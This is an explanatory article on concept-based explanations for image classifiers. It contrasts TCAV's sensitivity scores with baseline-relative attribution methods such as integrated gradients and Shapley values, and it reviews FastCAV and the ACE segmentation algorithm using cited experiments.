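# Concept-based explanations that score concepts by attribution rather than sensitivity

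## What concept-based explanations are and how their scores differ

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output using concepts, which are properties that people recognise in the input, such as a texture, a part or an object. It gives each concept a score for how much it mattered. For a photograph that a network classifies as a vehicle, wheels might get a high score and the road beneath them a low one. Scoring rules define "mattered" differently. The best-known rule, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), tests whether the output would rise if the concept became slightly stronger. Other rules measure how much of the output the concept contributed, and the two kinds of score can differ completely for the same image.

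Most of this research concerns image classifiers. A classifier passes an image's pixel values through a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, its activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and a fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The gradient of a class's logit (zebra, for example) with respect to a layer's activations lists how fast that logit would change if each activation rose a little while the others stayed fixed.

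Concept methods usually work at one chosen layer, which splits the network in two. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) write the split as $f = g \circ h$. The early part $h$ turns an input $x$ into activations $z = h(x)$, and the prediction head $g$ turns $z$ into outputs. The split doesn't change the network's behaviour, but its position affects how hard the scoring is, because $g$ is typically just a weighted sum plus a constant if the split comes right before the last layer, while an earlier split leaves several nonlinear layers inside $g$.

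### From heatmaps to concepts

The usual way to explain an image classifier is with a heatmap, which shows a score for every pixel as a colour over the image. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) found that heatmaps were still the most common way to mark the important regions of an image.

A heatmap shows which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) discusses a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The heatmap highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether the colour of those parts, their shape or both had led to the classification. In another example, a network sorted three faces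 into three different age groups, and the heatmaps highlighted the eye region every time. The paper's concept-level method traced the youngest estimate to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles among other things. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes the missing information as the "what" that should accompany the "where".

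Heatmaps can mislead even when location is all the viewer needs to know. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, which introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture by testing it on photographs without captions. Fifty people then looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption were. The heatmaps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and participants were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two heatmap methods, but the task should have been easy because the caption sat in its own strip at the bottom of the image.

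### What a concept method has to supply

Any concept method needs a way to find concepts, a way to represent them in a layer, and a scoring rule.

A researcher can choose concepts in advance and collect example images of each, as Kim and colleagues did with as few as 30 photographs per concept. Alternatively, an algorithm can search for patterns that recur across many images, and a person then inspects and names them.

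The representation links the concept to a layer's activations. It is often a direction in the layer's activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). An input whose activations lie further along that direction counts as containing more of the concept. The representation can also be a single channel of the layer, or a grid of numbers that records how strongly the concept appears at each position in the image. Kůr and colleagues therefore separate the representation from the concept, which they define as a function from inputs to a number between 0 (absent) and 1 (present).

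Scoring is a separate step because a network can encode a concept without using it. Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard photographed on grass, where "grass" may help to describe the activations but have little to do with the classification. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to report whether a bar was horizontal or vertical. The bar was red or green independently of its orientation, so colour was no help with the task. The network reached 100% accuracy on test images, yet its activations encoded colour well enough for the researchers to build a significant CAV for it. Recent papers treat this gap between encoding and use as the reason for having a scoring rule. *α-TCAV* (2026) separates whether a network encodes a concept from whether the prediction uses it, and *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes CAV-based scores as an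 attempt to get from the first to the second.

*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that any rule that scores input features can also score concepts if we treat the concepts as the features. Most of the definitions below therefore come from work on pixels and table columns.

### Sensitivity and attribution

Suppose the representation reduces a layer to two concept strengths, $a$ for stripes and $b$ for grass, and the head $g(a,b)$ computes the zebra logit from them. The sensitivity score of stripes is the derivative $\partial g/\partial a$ at the current values, the rate at which the logit would rise if the stripes became slightly stronger. The attribution score of stripes is the share of the logit's change from some reference state that the attribution rule assigns to them.

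Suppose the head computes the logit $g(a,b) = 2a + 0.1b$, where $a$ is the strength of stripes and $b$ the strength of grass. An image with $a = 0$ and $b = 5$ has a logit of 0.5. The derivatives are 2 for stripes and 0.1 for grass, so by sensitivity stripes matter twenty times as much. Attribution instead measures each concept's contribution relative to a reference state, here one in which both strengths are zero. The contributions are $2 \times 0 = 0$ for stripes and $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ for grass, so grass accounts for the whole logit. Both results are correct, since adding stripes would raise the logit quickly even though this image has none.

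Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) illustrate the difference between sensitivity and attribution with an investment example in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. An investor puts \$100,000 in one investment and \$1,000 in another, and the total value in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would add more to the total if it went into the second investment. But the first investment contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

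In a linear head like these, multiplying the derivative by the strength of the concept gives the contribution. In a nonlinear head, this can fail. Let $g(a) = \min(a, 1)$, which rises with $a$ until it reaches 1 and then stays flat, and let $a = 3$. The output is 1. The derivative is 0, because a small change in $a$ doesn't change the output. The contribution measured from $a = 0$ is 1, the entire output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses this function, written another way, as its main argument against taking the gradient as an attribution. Flat regions are common in neural networks, so a concept's sensitivity score can be 0 because the concept is strongly present.

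Schrouff and colleagues note that a high derivative along a concept's direction can accompany a small effect, such as a rise in the predicted probability from 0.9 to 0.92, or a large one, such as a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The derivative measures the slope at one point, not how far that slope continues.

The better score depends on what one wants to know. Ancona and colleagues recommend sensitivity for working out how to alter an input to change the output, as when an attacker wants to fool a classifier with a small edit. They think people usually want the contribution when explaining an output the network has already produced. That seems right for most audits, where someone asks why the network classified a particular scan as diseased. But a contribution is always relative to a reference state, which someone has to choose.

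### Baselines, integrated gradients and the Shapley value

The reference state, called the baseline, stands for "no information" or, when scoring concepts, "concept absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline and advise checking that the network's output for it is close to zero, so that the contributions can be read as shares of the output for the image being explained.

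The choice of baseline can change the result a great deal. If the baseline in the stripes example is a typical zebra photograph with $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, whose logit is 2.5, stripes receive $-2$ and grass receives 0. The explanation changes from "grass produced this logit" to "missing stripes lowered it", although the head and the image are the same. A zero baseline cannot show the effect of missing stripes, because a concept with zero strength does not differ from that baseline. Zero may also be an arbitrary point on the scale, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns for models that use data about people. The paper's alternative is an average baseline, but this gives somebody of exactly average height a score of zero for height.

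The simplest attribution rule sets one concept at a time to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This works well when concepts don't interact, but interactions can make it count the same output twice. For the head $\min(a, b)$ at $a = 1$, $b = 3$, the output is 1, and setting either concept to its baseline of 0 lowers the output to 0. Each concept therefore scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the output. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both avoid this double counting.

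Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline $z'$ to the actual values $z$, averages the gradient along the way and multiplies it by the distance travelled. For concept $i$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(z) = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g\big(z' + t(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_i}\,dt .$$

For $\min(a,1)$ with $a$ going from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest. The average gradient is 1/3 and the distance is 3, so the score is their product, 1, which equals the change in the function's output. In practice, the integral is approximated by evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points. The scores sum to $g(z) - g(z')$, a property called attribution completeness.

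The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let $N$ be the set of players and $v(S)$ the payoff that a subset $S$ can obtain without the others. Player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds when it joins the group $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$ when the players join in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount a player adds over all possible orders, and the players' values sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

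To apply the Shapley value to a network, one treats the concepts as the players and decides what $v(S)$ should be when some of them are missing. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that this choice can change the scores substantially, even though the Shapley formula is known for being unique. One option, which they call Baseline Shapley, keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and sets the others to the baseline. Another averages the model's output over all data that match the input on $S$. In one of their examples, the output is $y^2$ and does not depend on a second variable $x$, but in the data $x = 5$ occurs only with $y = 5$, so knowing $x$ is as informative as knowing $y$. The averaging option therefore gives $x$ half the credit, while Baseline Shapley gives it none.

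Integrated gradients and Baseline Shapley can disagree too. For $\min(a,b)$ with $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and a zero baseline, integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to $a$, because $a is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Baseline Shapley attributes 1/2 to each concept, because neither raises the output alone and whichever is added second raises it by 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who favour integrated gradients, concede that preferring one answer here is "somewhat subjective". They also object to the Shapley value on practical grounds. It takes a lot of computation, since an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 players, and it evaluates mixtures of input and baseline that may resemble nothing in the training data. Using concepts instead of pixels reduces the computation, because ten concepts have only 1,024 subsets, but the method still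 evaluates unnatural mixtures.

These disagreements don't arise when the head is linear and the baseline is fixed. For $2a + 0.1b$ with a zero baseline, removal, integrated gradients, Baseline Shapley and gradient times input all give scores of 0 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

### One prediction or a whole class

Explanations can be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering a class or a population. In an example from Schrouff and colleagues, a doctor may ask why a diagnostic model gave one patient a diagnosis, or why it gives that diagnosis to such patients in general. Heatmaps are local, and averaging them over many images rarely helps because the same pixel may fall on an eye in one image and on grass in another. Averaging concept scores is more sensible because "stripes" means the same thing in every image. Standard TCAV is global and reports the fraction of a class's images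 for which the sensitivity is positive.

A global score can hide which concepts mattered for a particular image. Fel and colleagues found that peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images in the class "lemon". But when the same network classified a picture of a cathedral roof as a lemon, the local scores pointed to a wedge shape. The class-wide ranking alone would have suggested the wrong cause. Averaging signed contributions can also hide a concept's influence, because a concept that raises the logit in half the images and lowers it equally in the other half gets a score of zero.

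Papers in this literature use the same terms differently. Ancona and colleagues use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, even when both describe a single input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts that usage and acknowledges that other authors mean something else. Sundararajan and colleagues also use "sensitivity" to name a requirement, roughly that a feature which changes the output must get a nonzero score, and the plain gradient fails it.

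The term "attribution" causes the most confusion. Kim and colleagues themselves call TCAV a "concept attribution approach", and *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes it similarly. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) lists TCAV under "Concept Attribution" with ConceptSHAP, a method based on Shapley values. *LIBERTy* (2026) also uses one label for both, but explains that TCAV measures sensitivity along a direction while ConceptSHAP divides credit among concepts. The formula is a better guide than the label. A bare derivative, or a count of its signs, is a sensitivity score even if it is called attribution, while an attribution score always involves a comparison with a baseline.

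## TCAV: scoring a concept by the model's sensitivity to it

TCAV tests whether a trained classifier responds to a concept, such as stripes, that an analyst chooses. The classifier doesn't need retraining, and the concept need not be one of its classes or a label in its training data. The analyst supplies example images, and TCAV returns a number between 0 and 1 for each combination of concept, class and layer.

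### From example images to a score

The analyst first collects images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects for stripes, and a set of random images for contrast. The early part of the network, $h$, turns each image into activations at the chosen layer. In an image network, these activations usually form a grid with several channels at each position, which the method flattens into one long list.

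A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart. It computes a weighted sum $w \cdot z + b$ of the activations $z$ and assigns an image to the concept if the result is positive. The boundary between the two sides is flat and lies where the sum is zero. The CAV, written $v_C$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the concept images. The original code uses a linear support vector machine, which finds a boundary with a wide margin on both sides, but other linear classifiers work too.

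The accuracy of this classifier on new images indicates whether the layer encodes the concept. Kim and colleagues found that colours were easy to separate throughout a network, while accuracy for objects and people rose in the later layers. They also used CAVs to rank images, which can show what a set of examples has in common. A CAV trained on photographs of CEOs ranked pinstripes highest among pictures of stripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the photographs.

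The next step measures how the class's logit responds to a small push along the CAV. If $g_k$ is the part of the prediction head that computes the logit of class $k$, the conceptual sensitivity of that class to concept $C$ for an image $x$ is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{g_k\big(h(x) + \epsilon v_C\big) - g_k\big(h(x)\big)}{\epsilon} = \nabla g_k\big(h(x)\big) \cdot v_C .$$

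Suppose a layer has only two activations, the gradient of the zebra logit is $(2, -1)$ and the CAV for stripes is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The sensitivity is $2 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, which is positive, so moving the activations slightly in the direction of the CAV would raise the zebra logit.

TCAV repeats this for a set $X_k$ of images from the class and reports the fraction with a positive sensitivity:

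$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|}.$$

If five zebra photographs have sensitivities of 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. A score near 1 means the concept pushes almost every image towards the class, and a score near 0 usually means it pushes them away. People usually take a score of 0.5 to mean that the concept has no consistent effect.

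Related concepts such as brown hair and black hair often have similar CAVs. To compare them, the analyst can train the classifier to separate one concept from the other instead of from random images. Kim and colleagues call the resulting vector a relative CAV and use relative CAVs in many of their experiments.

TCAV was applied to two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. The concept "red" scored highly for fire engines, "stripes" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Other results, such as a high score for "female" in the class "apron", pointed to bias in the training data. "Arms" scored higher for dumbbells than the other concepts tested, which agreed with an earlier finding that images generated to excite a "dumbbell" neuron showed an arm holding the weight.

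### What the significance test rules out

A linear classifier will produce a direction for any two sets of images, even two random ones, so Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different batch of random images. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, with a stricter threshold to allow for multiple tests. In one GoogLeNet layer, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed the test. In the layers that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

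Schrouff and colleagues report, after consulting TCAV's developers, that the published code instead compares the concept's scores with those of CAVs trained on random images in place of concept images. Yeh and colleagues also describe the test this way. A direction between two random sets is as likely to point one way as the other, so its scores should average about 0.5 and the two versions of the test should often agree. They can differ if many sensitivities are exactly zero, because an image with zero sensitivity lowers every direction's score.

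Either version guards against a score that depends on which random photographs the analyst drew. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, and so reach opposite conclusions about whether a concept matters. They proved, under mild assumptions, that the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$ as the number $N$ of random images grows. Experiments on images, tables, text and multimodal data showed the same trend. The variance of the sensitivities falls at the same rate, but the variance of the TCAV score may not, because an image whose true sensitivity is zero can land on either side of the threshold however accurate the CAV is. Averaging the score over $s$ independent runs reduces its variance roughly in proportion to $1/s$.

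A significant result is weak evidence of a large effect. If every run gives a score close to 0.6, the difference from 0.5 will be significant even if the effect on the logit is tiny. The runs also reuse the same concept images, so the test cannot detect whether those images share something other than the intended concept. Finally, the test does not establish that the network uses the concept, for a reason that is easiest to see at the last layer.

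There the head is usually a weighted sum, so its gradient is the same list of weights, $w_k$, for every image. The sensitivity $w_k \cdot v_C$ is then also the same for every image, and the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Even a concept unrelated to the class will almost always have a small positive or negative sensitivity, and so a score of 1 or 0, because two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular. If the sign varies from run to run, the average score may stay near 0.5 and the test will reject the concept. If the sign stays the same, the concept passes with the highest or lowest possible score.

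### Counting signs discards magnitude

A concept with a sensitivity of 0.01 for every image of a class gets a TCAV score of 1, and so does a concept with a sensitivity of 5 for every image. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

Schrouff and colleagues found such a tie in practice. They tested a network's "basketball" class for the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop, and all four concepts scored 1. Perceived gender scored 0.85 and perceived race 0.91. These scores don't show whether the ball mattered more than the floor, or whether the network relied on race almost as much as on the ball.

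TCAV uses the sign count because a fraction of images is easy to read and compare. The length of the gradient has no natural scale, so a sensitivity of 5 has no obvious meaning by itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that a metric could take magnitude into account.

Experiments give conflicting evidence on how much the loss of magnitude matters. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, the TCAV scores closely followed the networks' actual reliance on picture and caption. For cabs, the picture concept scored highly in all four networks, which matched their accuracy on photographs without captions. For cucumbers, the picture concept's score rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the accuracy without captions.

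De Santis and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a different outcome. They trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and added a letter in a coloured square to between 0% and 100% of the training images. To see whether a network relied on the object or on the letter, they tested it on 200 images per class that carried the wrong letter. Accuracy fell as the share of training images with letters rose, and fell fastest for cucumbers. For the network trained without letters, the TCAV scores were high for the objects and neutral or negative for the letters, as they should be. But the other networks had high scores for both, even though their accuracy differed.

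De Santis and colleagues were proposing a rival score, and both experiments used small purpose-built datasets, so neither shows how often the problem occurs. Still, TCAV's definition does not make the score rise with a concept's importance once the sensitivities are positive. Even when the score does follow importance, as in the caption experiment, an analyst without the ground truth cannot tell that it does.

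*α-TCAV* partly fixes this by passing each image's sensitivity through a smooth S-shaped curve instead of counting it as 0 or 1, so a value near zero counts as about one half. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the curve's steepness, and a very steep curve gives back the original score. One choice of $\alpha$ matches the average score of the usual multi-run procedure with no more variance, while training only a single CAV on all the images. Another makes each image's value an estimate of the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. The smooth curve makes scores for borderline concepts more stable, but sensitivities well above zero still count as nearly 1, so strong and very strong concepts still get nearly the same score.

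### A derivative at one point misses saturation

The sensitivity describes only how the logit responds to a small step from the image's current activations. As the $\min(a, 1)$ example showed, it can be zero for a concept that has saturated the logit, meaning the concept has already raised the logit as far as it can.

The sign count makes this worse because it treats zero sensitivity the same as negative sensitivity. Suppose stripes have saturated the zebra logit in eight of ten photographs, and more stripes would still raise it in the other two. The TCAV score is then 0.2, which an analyst would normally read as evidence that stripes count against "zebra", even though removing the stripes might sharply lower the logit in all ten.

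In a real network the derivative is rarely exactly zero, since a CAV spans many activations and some of them will still affect the logit. The derivative's sign then depends on these small remaining effects, which may have nothing to do with why the network recognised the zebra. Keeping the magnitudes would not solve this, because the magnitude is small when the concept has already raised the logit about as far as it can. The score would have to compare the image with a state in which the concept is absent.

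### Encoded but unused: the coloured bars

In the coloured-bars experiment, a three-layer network had to report only a bar's orientation, and it did so without error. Schrouff and colleagues first checked that the network ignored colour. Changing only a bar's colour moved the output probability by just 0.0011 on average. A correct concept score for colour should therefore show no effect.

Even so, the CAVs in all three layers separated red from green bars perfectly on new images, just as they separated horizontal from vertical ones. Colour also received a significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. Its sensitivities were smaller than those of orientation, but the score did not reflect this difference because it counts only signs. The supposed effect of colour was also inconsistent, positive in the first two layers and negative in the third.

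The researchers trained a second network to report colour, and its layers barely encoded orientation, so the result did not hold in reverse. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation, the orientation CAVs reached 59 in the first layer and 51 in the third. The two networks may differ because a weighted sum of pixel values is enough to tell red from green, so colour passes through a network easily even when the task doesn't require it. If so, simple properties such as colour are especially likely to produce this kind of false positive.

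Schrouff and colleagues also compared each concept's scores in the two networks. A concept should score 1 in the network that uses it and 0.5 in the network that doesn't, a difference of 0.5. Across two concepts and three layers, the median difference was 0 in three cases, 1 in two and 0.93 in one. In five of the six cases, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 1. The scores of unused concepts were at the extremes rather than near 0.5, much as expected from the argument about the last layer.

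The bars are an artificial case, and few real networks ignore a visible property so completely. The result is if anything more worrying for real networks, where nobody knows in advance which concepts should score 0.5. The experiment also shows that a concept can have an accurate CAV and a significant TCAV score yet have almost no effect on the output.

### What TCAV remains good for

De Santis and colleagues think TCAV is still valuable for finding out whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class. This question is narrower than how much the concept contributed to a prediction, and auditors often start with it. For example, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses CAVs where the concept is a suspected confounder, a feature that happens to accompany a class in the training data without being part of it.

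Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use for diagnosis scored high and an irrelevant one scored low. But for grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 also scored fairly high. This suggested a reason for an error that the researchers could observe without TCAV, which was that the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

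The coloured-bar experiment suggests treating even this kind of result as a lead. A significant score shows that moving along the concept's direction changes the logit reproducibly, but the change may be negligible. Where possible, the analyst should then change the concept in the images themselves, as Schrouff and colleagues did by recolouring the bars, and check whether the output changes. Yeh and colleagues also point out that a list of significant concepts may include several that are mildly related to a prediction but omit the main one.

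TCAV scores also cannot show how a prediction divides among concepts. Four concepts can each score 1, so the scores are not shares of a total. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity, by Schrouff and colleagues, and Visual-TCAV still use CAVs but measure concepts' contributions relative to a baseline.

### FastCAV: computing the vectors faster

Training hundreds of classifiers for every concept and layer is slow, because layers can be very large. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image classifier, has 100,352 activations, and the last layer before the output of the newer EVA-02-L/14 has more than a million. Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, avoid training a classifier. They average the activations of the concept images, average the activations of all images in both sets, and subtract:

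$$v_C \propto \hat\mu_{\text{concept}} - \hat\mu_{\text{all}} .$$

The overall mean lies on the line between the concept mean and the random mean, so this vector has the same direction as the difference between those two means. De Santis and colleagues note that Martin and Weller had already proposed that difference as a CAV in 2019. Schmalwasser and colleagues analyze when this difference matches a support vector machine and add a large comparison.

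The match requires strong assumptions. Both sets of activations must follow Gaussian distributions that spread equally in every direction, and nearly all the examples must help determine the support vector machine's boundary. The last condition is more plausible in large layers. In seven networks, 52% to 88% of the concept images and 79% to almost 100% of the random images helped determine the boundary.

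The comparison used 60 concept images and 60 random images per CAV. FastCAV was on average 46 times faster, and up to 64 times. For the last layer of EVA-02-L/14, one CAV took 6 seconds instead of 252, so 500 runs for a single concept would take about 51 minutes instead of 35 hours.

The two methods had similar accuracy, with FastCAV slightly higher in most networks. But in one layer of a vision transformer, FastCAV separated the images with 55% accuracy, compared with 95% for the support vector machine. Accuracy differed by more than 25 percentage points for 2.8% of the CAVs, though FastCAV was more accurate in more than half of those cases. An analyst can catch such failures by checking accuracy on held-out images before computing any scores.

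FastCAV's vectors also changed less when Schmalwasser and colleagues drew new random images. The average cosine similarity between repeated CAVs (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.60 to 0.83 with FastCAV, compared with 0.22 to 0.45 with the support vector machine. When they used both kinds of CAV to compute TCAV scores for GoogLeNet, the conclusions were much the same. For ladybirds, "polka-dotted" and "striped" mattered more than "zigzagged" with either method, and the scores usually varied less with FastCAV.

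This speed makes larger studies practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a ResNet50 from scratch and computed CAVs for a collection of textures after every epoch (one pass through the training data), using 100 random sets each time. The early and middle layers were more likely to learn textures than the last ones.

But a faster CAV doesn't change how the TCAV score is calculated, which is still by counting the signs of derivatives, each taken at a single point. A steadier vector might even make a false positive more likely for a concept the model doesn't use, because a tiny sensitivity with the same sign in every run will pass the significance test.

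## Finding concepts by cutting images into segments

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has thought of. For example, it can't show that a network recognises basketball scenes by the players' jerseys unless someone thinks to collect photographs of jerseys. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, an algorithm that searches for concepts in images of a class. It cuts the images into segments, groups the segments that the network treats as similar, and takes each group as a concept.

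### How ACE works

ACE starts from a trained classifier and a set of images from one class, 50 in the original experiments. It first cuts each image into superpixels, which are small groups of adjacent, similar pixels treated as one unit. For this it uses SLIC, an algorithm that Achanta and colleagues published in 2012. SLIC spreads the desired number of centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre nearest to it in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the two steps until the centres settle. The distance between a pixel and a centre is

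$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + m^2\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2},$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance across the image and $S$ the initial spacing of the centres. The parameter $m$ sets how much position counts. A large $m$ gives compact blocks, and a small one lets the segments follow colour edges more closely. Nothing in the formula refers to objects.

ACE runs SLIC on each image three times, asking for 15, 50 and 80 segments. For an image of 299 by 299 pixels, SLIC's initial cluster centres are about 77, 42 and 33 pixels apart. The coarse segments can capture whole objects, and the finer ones capture parts and textures. Fifty images yield about 7,250 segments.

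The algorithm then enlarges each segment to the classifier's input size, ignoring its proportions and filling any empty area with grey. It passes the result through the network and records the activations at one layer. Segments are treated as similar when the Euclidean distance between their activations is small. K-means clustering sorts the segments into 25 groups. From each group, ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to the group's average and drops the rest as outliers.

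Some clusters form by chance, so ACE also filters whole clusters. It keeps a cluster if the segments come from more than half of the images, if they come from more than a quarter of the images and outnumber the images, or if there are more than twice as many segments as images. (These sizes must refer to the clusters before trimming, since trimming leaves at most 40 segments per cluster and there are 50 images.) For the class "police van", ACE should keep a cluster of asphalt segments, since asphalt appears in almost every photograph, and discard a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph.

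Finally, ACE gives each cluster a TCAV score, using its segments as the concept images. Ghorbani and colleagues remark that "any other concept-importance score could be used" here. Someone who distrusts TCAV can therefore keep the clusters and measure their contributions instead, although a better score won't fix a bad cluster. CONE-SHAP, IMACS and Explain Any Concept all score image segments by contribution.

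### The tests on Inception-V3

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the classifier Inception-V3, using 100 randomly chosen classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. To test whether people found the concepts coherent, they showed 30 participants sets of six images and asked them to pick the one that didn't belong. The participants were right 99% of the time for concepts that ACE had discovered and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset.

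In a second task, participants saw four segments of one concept next to four random segments from the same class and chose the more meaningful set. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time. They also described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of descriptions. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

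These results show that the clusters look uniform, partly because ACE keeps only the 40 most central segments. Random segments are also an easy comparison. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *ConEx* while testing a rival to ACE. They highlighted a concept in a new image and asked 58 people to find the matching concept among five from the same class. With ACE's concepts, people chose correctly 58% of the time and considered only about half of the concepts recognisable.

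Ghorbani and colleagues next tested how important the concepts were. They segmented 1,000 new images, assigned each segment to the most similar concept, and then added or removed concepts in order of their TCAV scores. Adding the top five concepts restored about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing those five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The ranking by sensitivity therefore found concepts that contributed a lot, at least as a group. The test provides less evidence about the individual scores, because five concepts may cover most of an object. It also relies on images with holes in them, which the network never saw in training.

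The researchers also pasted examples of a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image, making 100 such images per class. For 20 of the classes, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. For more than half of the classes, it classified over 40% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. In those classes, the right textures and parts were often enough for a correct classification, even without their usual arrangement.

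ACE also found concepts that an analyst might not have tested. For basketball, the players' jerseys scored highest, ahead of the ball. The researchers checked 50 training images and found jerseys in 48. For carousels, the lights scored higher than the seats. The ranking of these concepts is less reliable than their discovery, because TCAV doesn't measure magnitude and gave the jersey and the ball the same score in the test by Schrouff and colleagues.

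### Segments that mix things, and duplicates

SLIC may put part of a wheel and part of its shadow in the same segment because both are dark. Ghorbani and colleagues knew that more advanced methods draw better boundaries, but chose superpixels because they are fast and work at any resolution. They relied on the clustering to discard bad segments. Some incoherent concepts survived, but none were among the five most important for any class.

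The damage can be worse in a class with poor data. Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *ConceptExplainer*, ran ACE on the network GoogLeNet and extracted 1,211 concepts from 143 ImageNet classes. Many of the concepts for the class "tiger cat" looked like random patches, and a tiger-stripe pattern counted most strongly against the class. The class contained mislabelled photographs of tigers. An analyst who saw only the concepts could have blamed the segmentation, the network or the labels.

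A fixed segmentation also can't be corrected in later steps. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of LIME, an older method that scores the segments of a single image. If the initial segmentation is poor, the explanation is poor too, and no later step refines it. ShapBPT instead builds a tree of regions and keeps splitting those with the highest scores. ACE offers a choice of segments by cutting each image at three resolutions, but it makes all the cuts before using the classifier.

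ACE can also produce duplicate concepts. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three separate concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues left open whether the network represents them differently. TCAV scores each concept on its own, so a duplicate makes the list longer without lowering the other scores. Attribution methods divide an output among the concepts, so duplicates can lower each other's scores. If any one of the three ocean concepts is enough to produce an output of 3, the Shapley value gives each of them 1, and each may rank below a concept that is less important than ocean as a whole but forms a single cluster.

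### Distortion from resizing and padding

ACE enlarges segments, so a wheel that takes up a twentieth of a photograph fills the whole input. Padding adds an outline and a flat grey area that ordinary photographs don't contain. The grey acts as a baseline, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) warns that the choice of baseline can bias the concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure works best for classifiers that are robust to changes in size and proportions.

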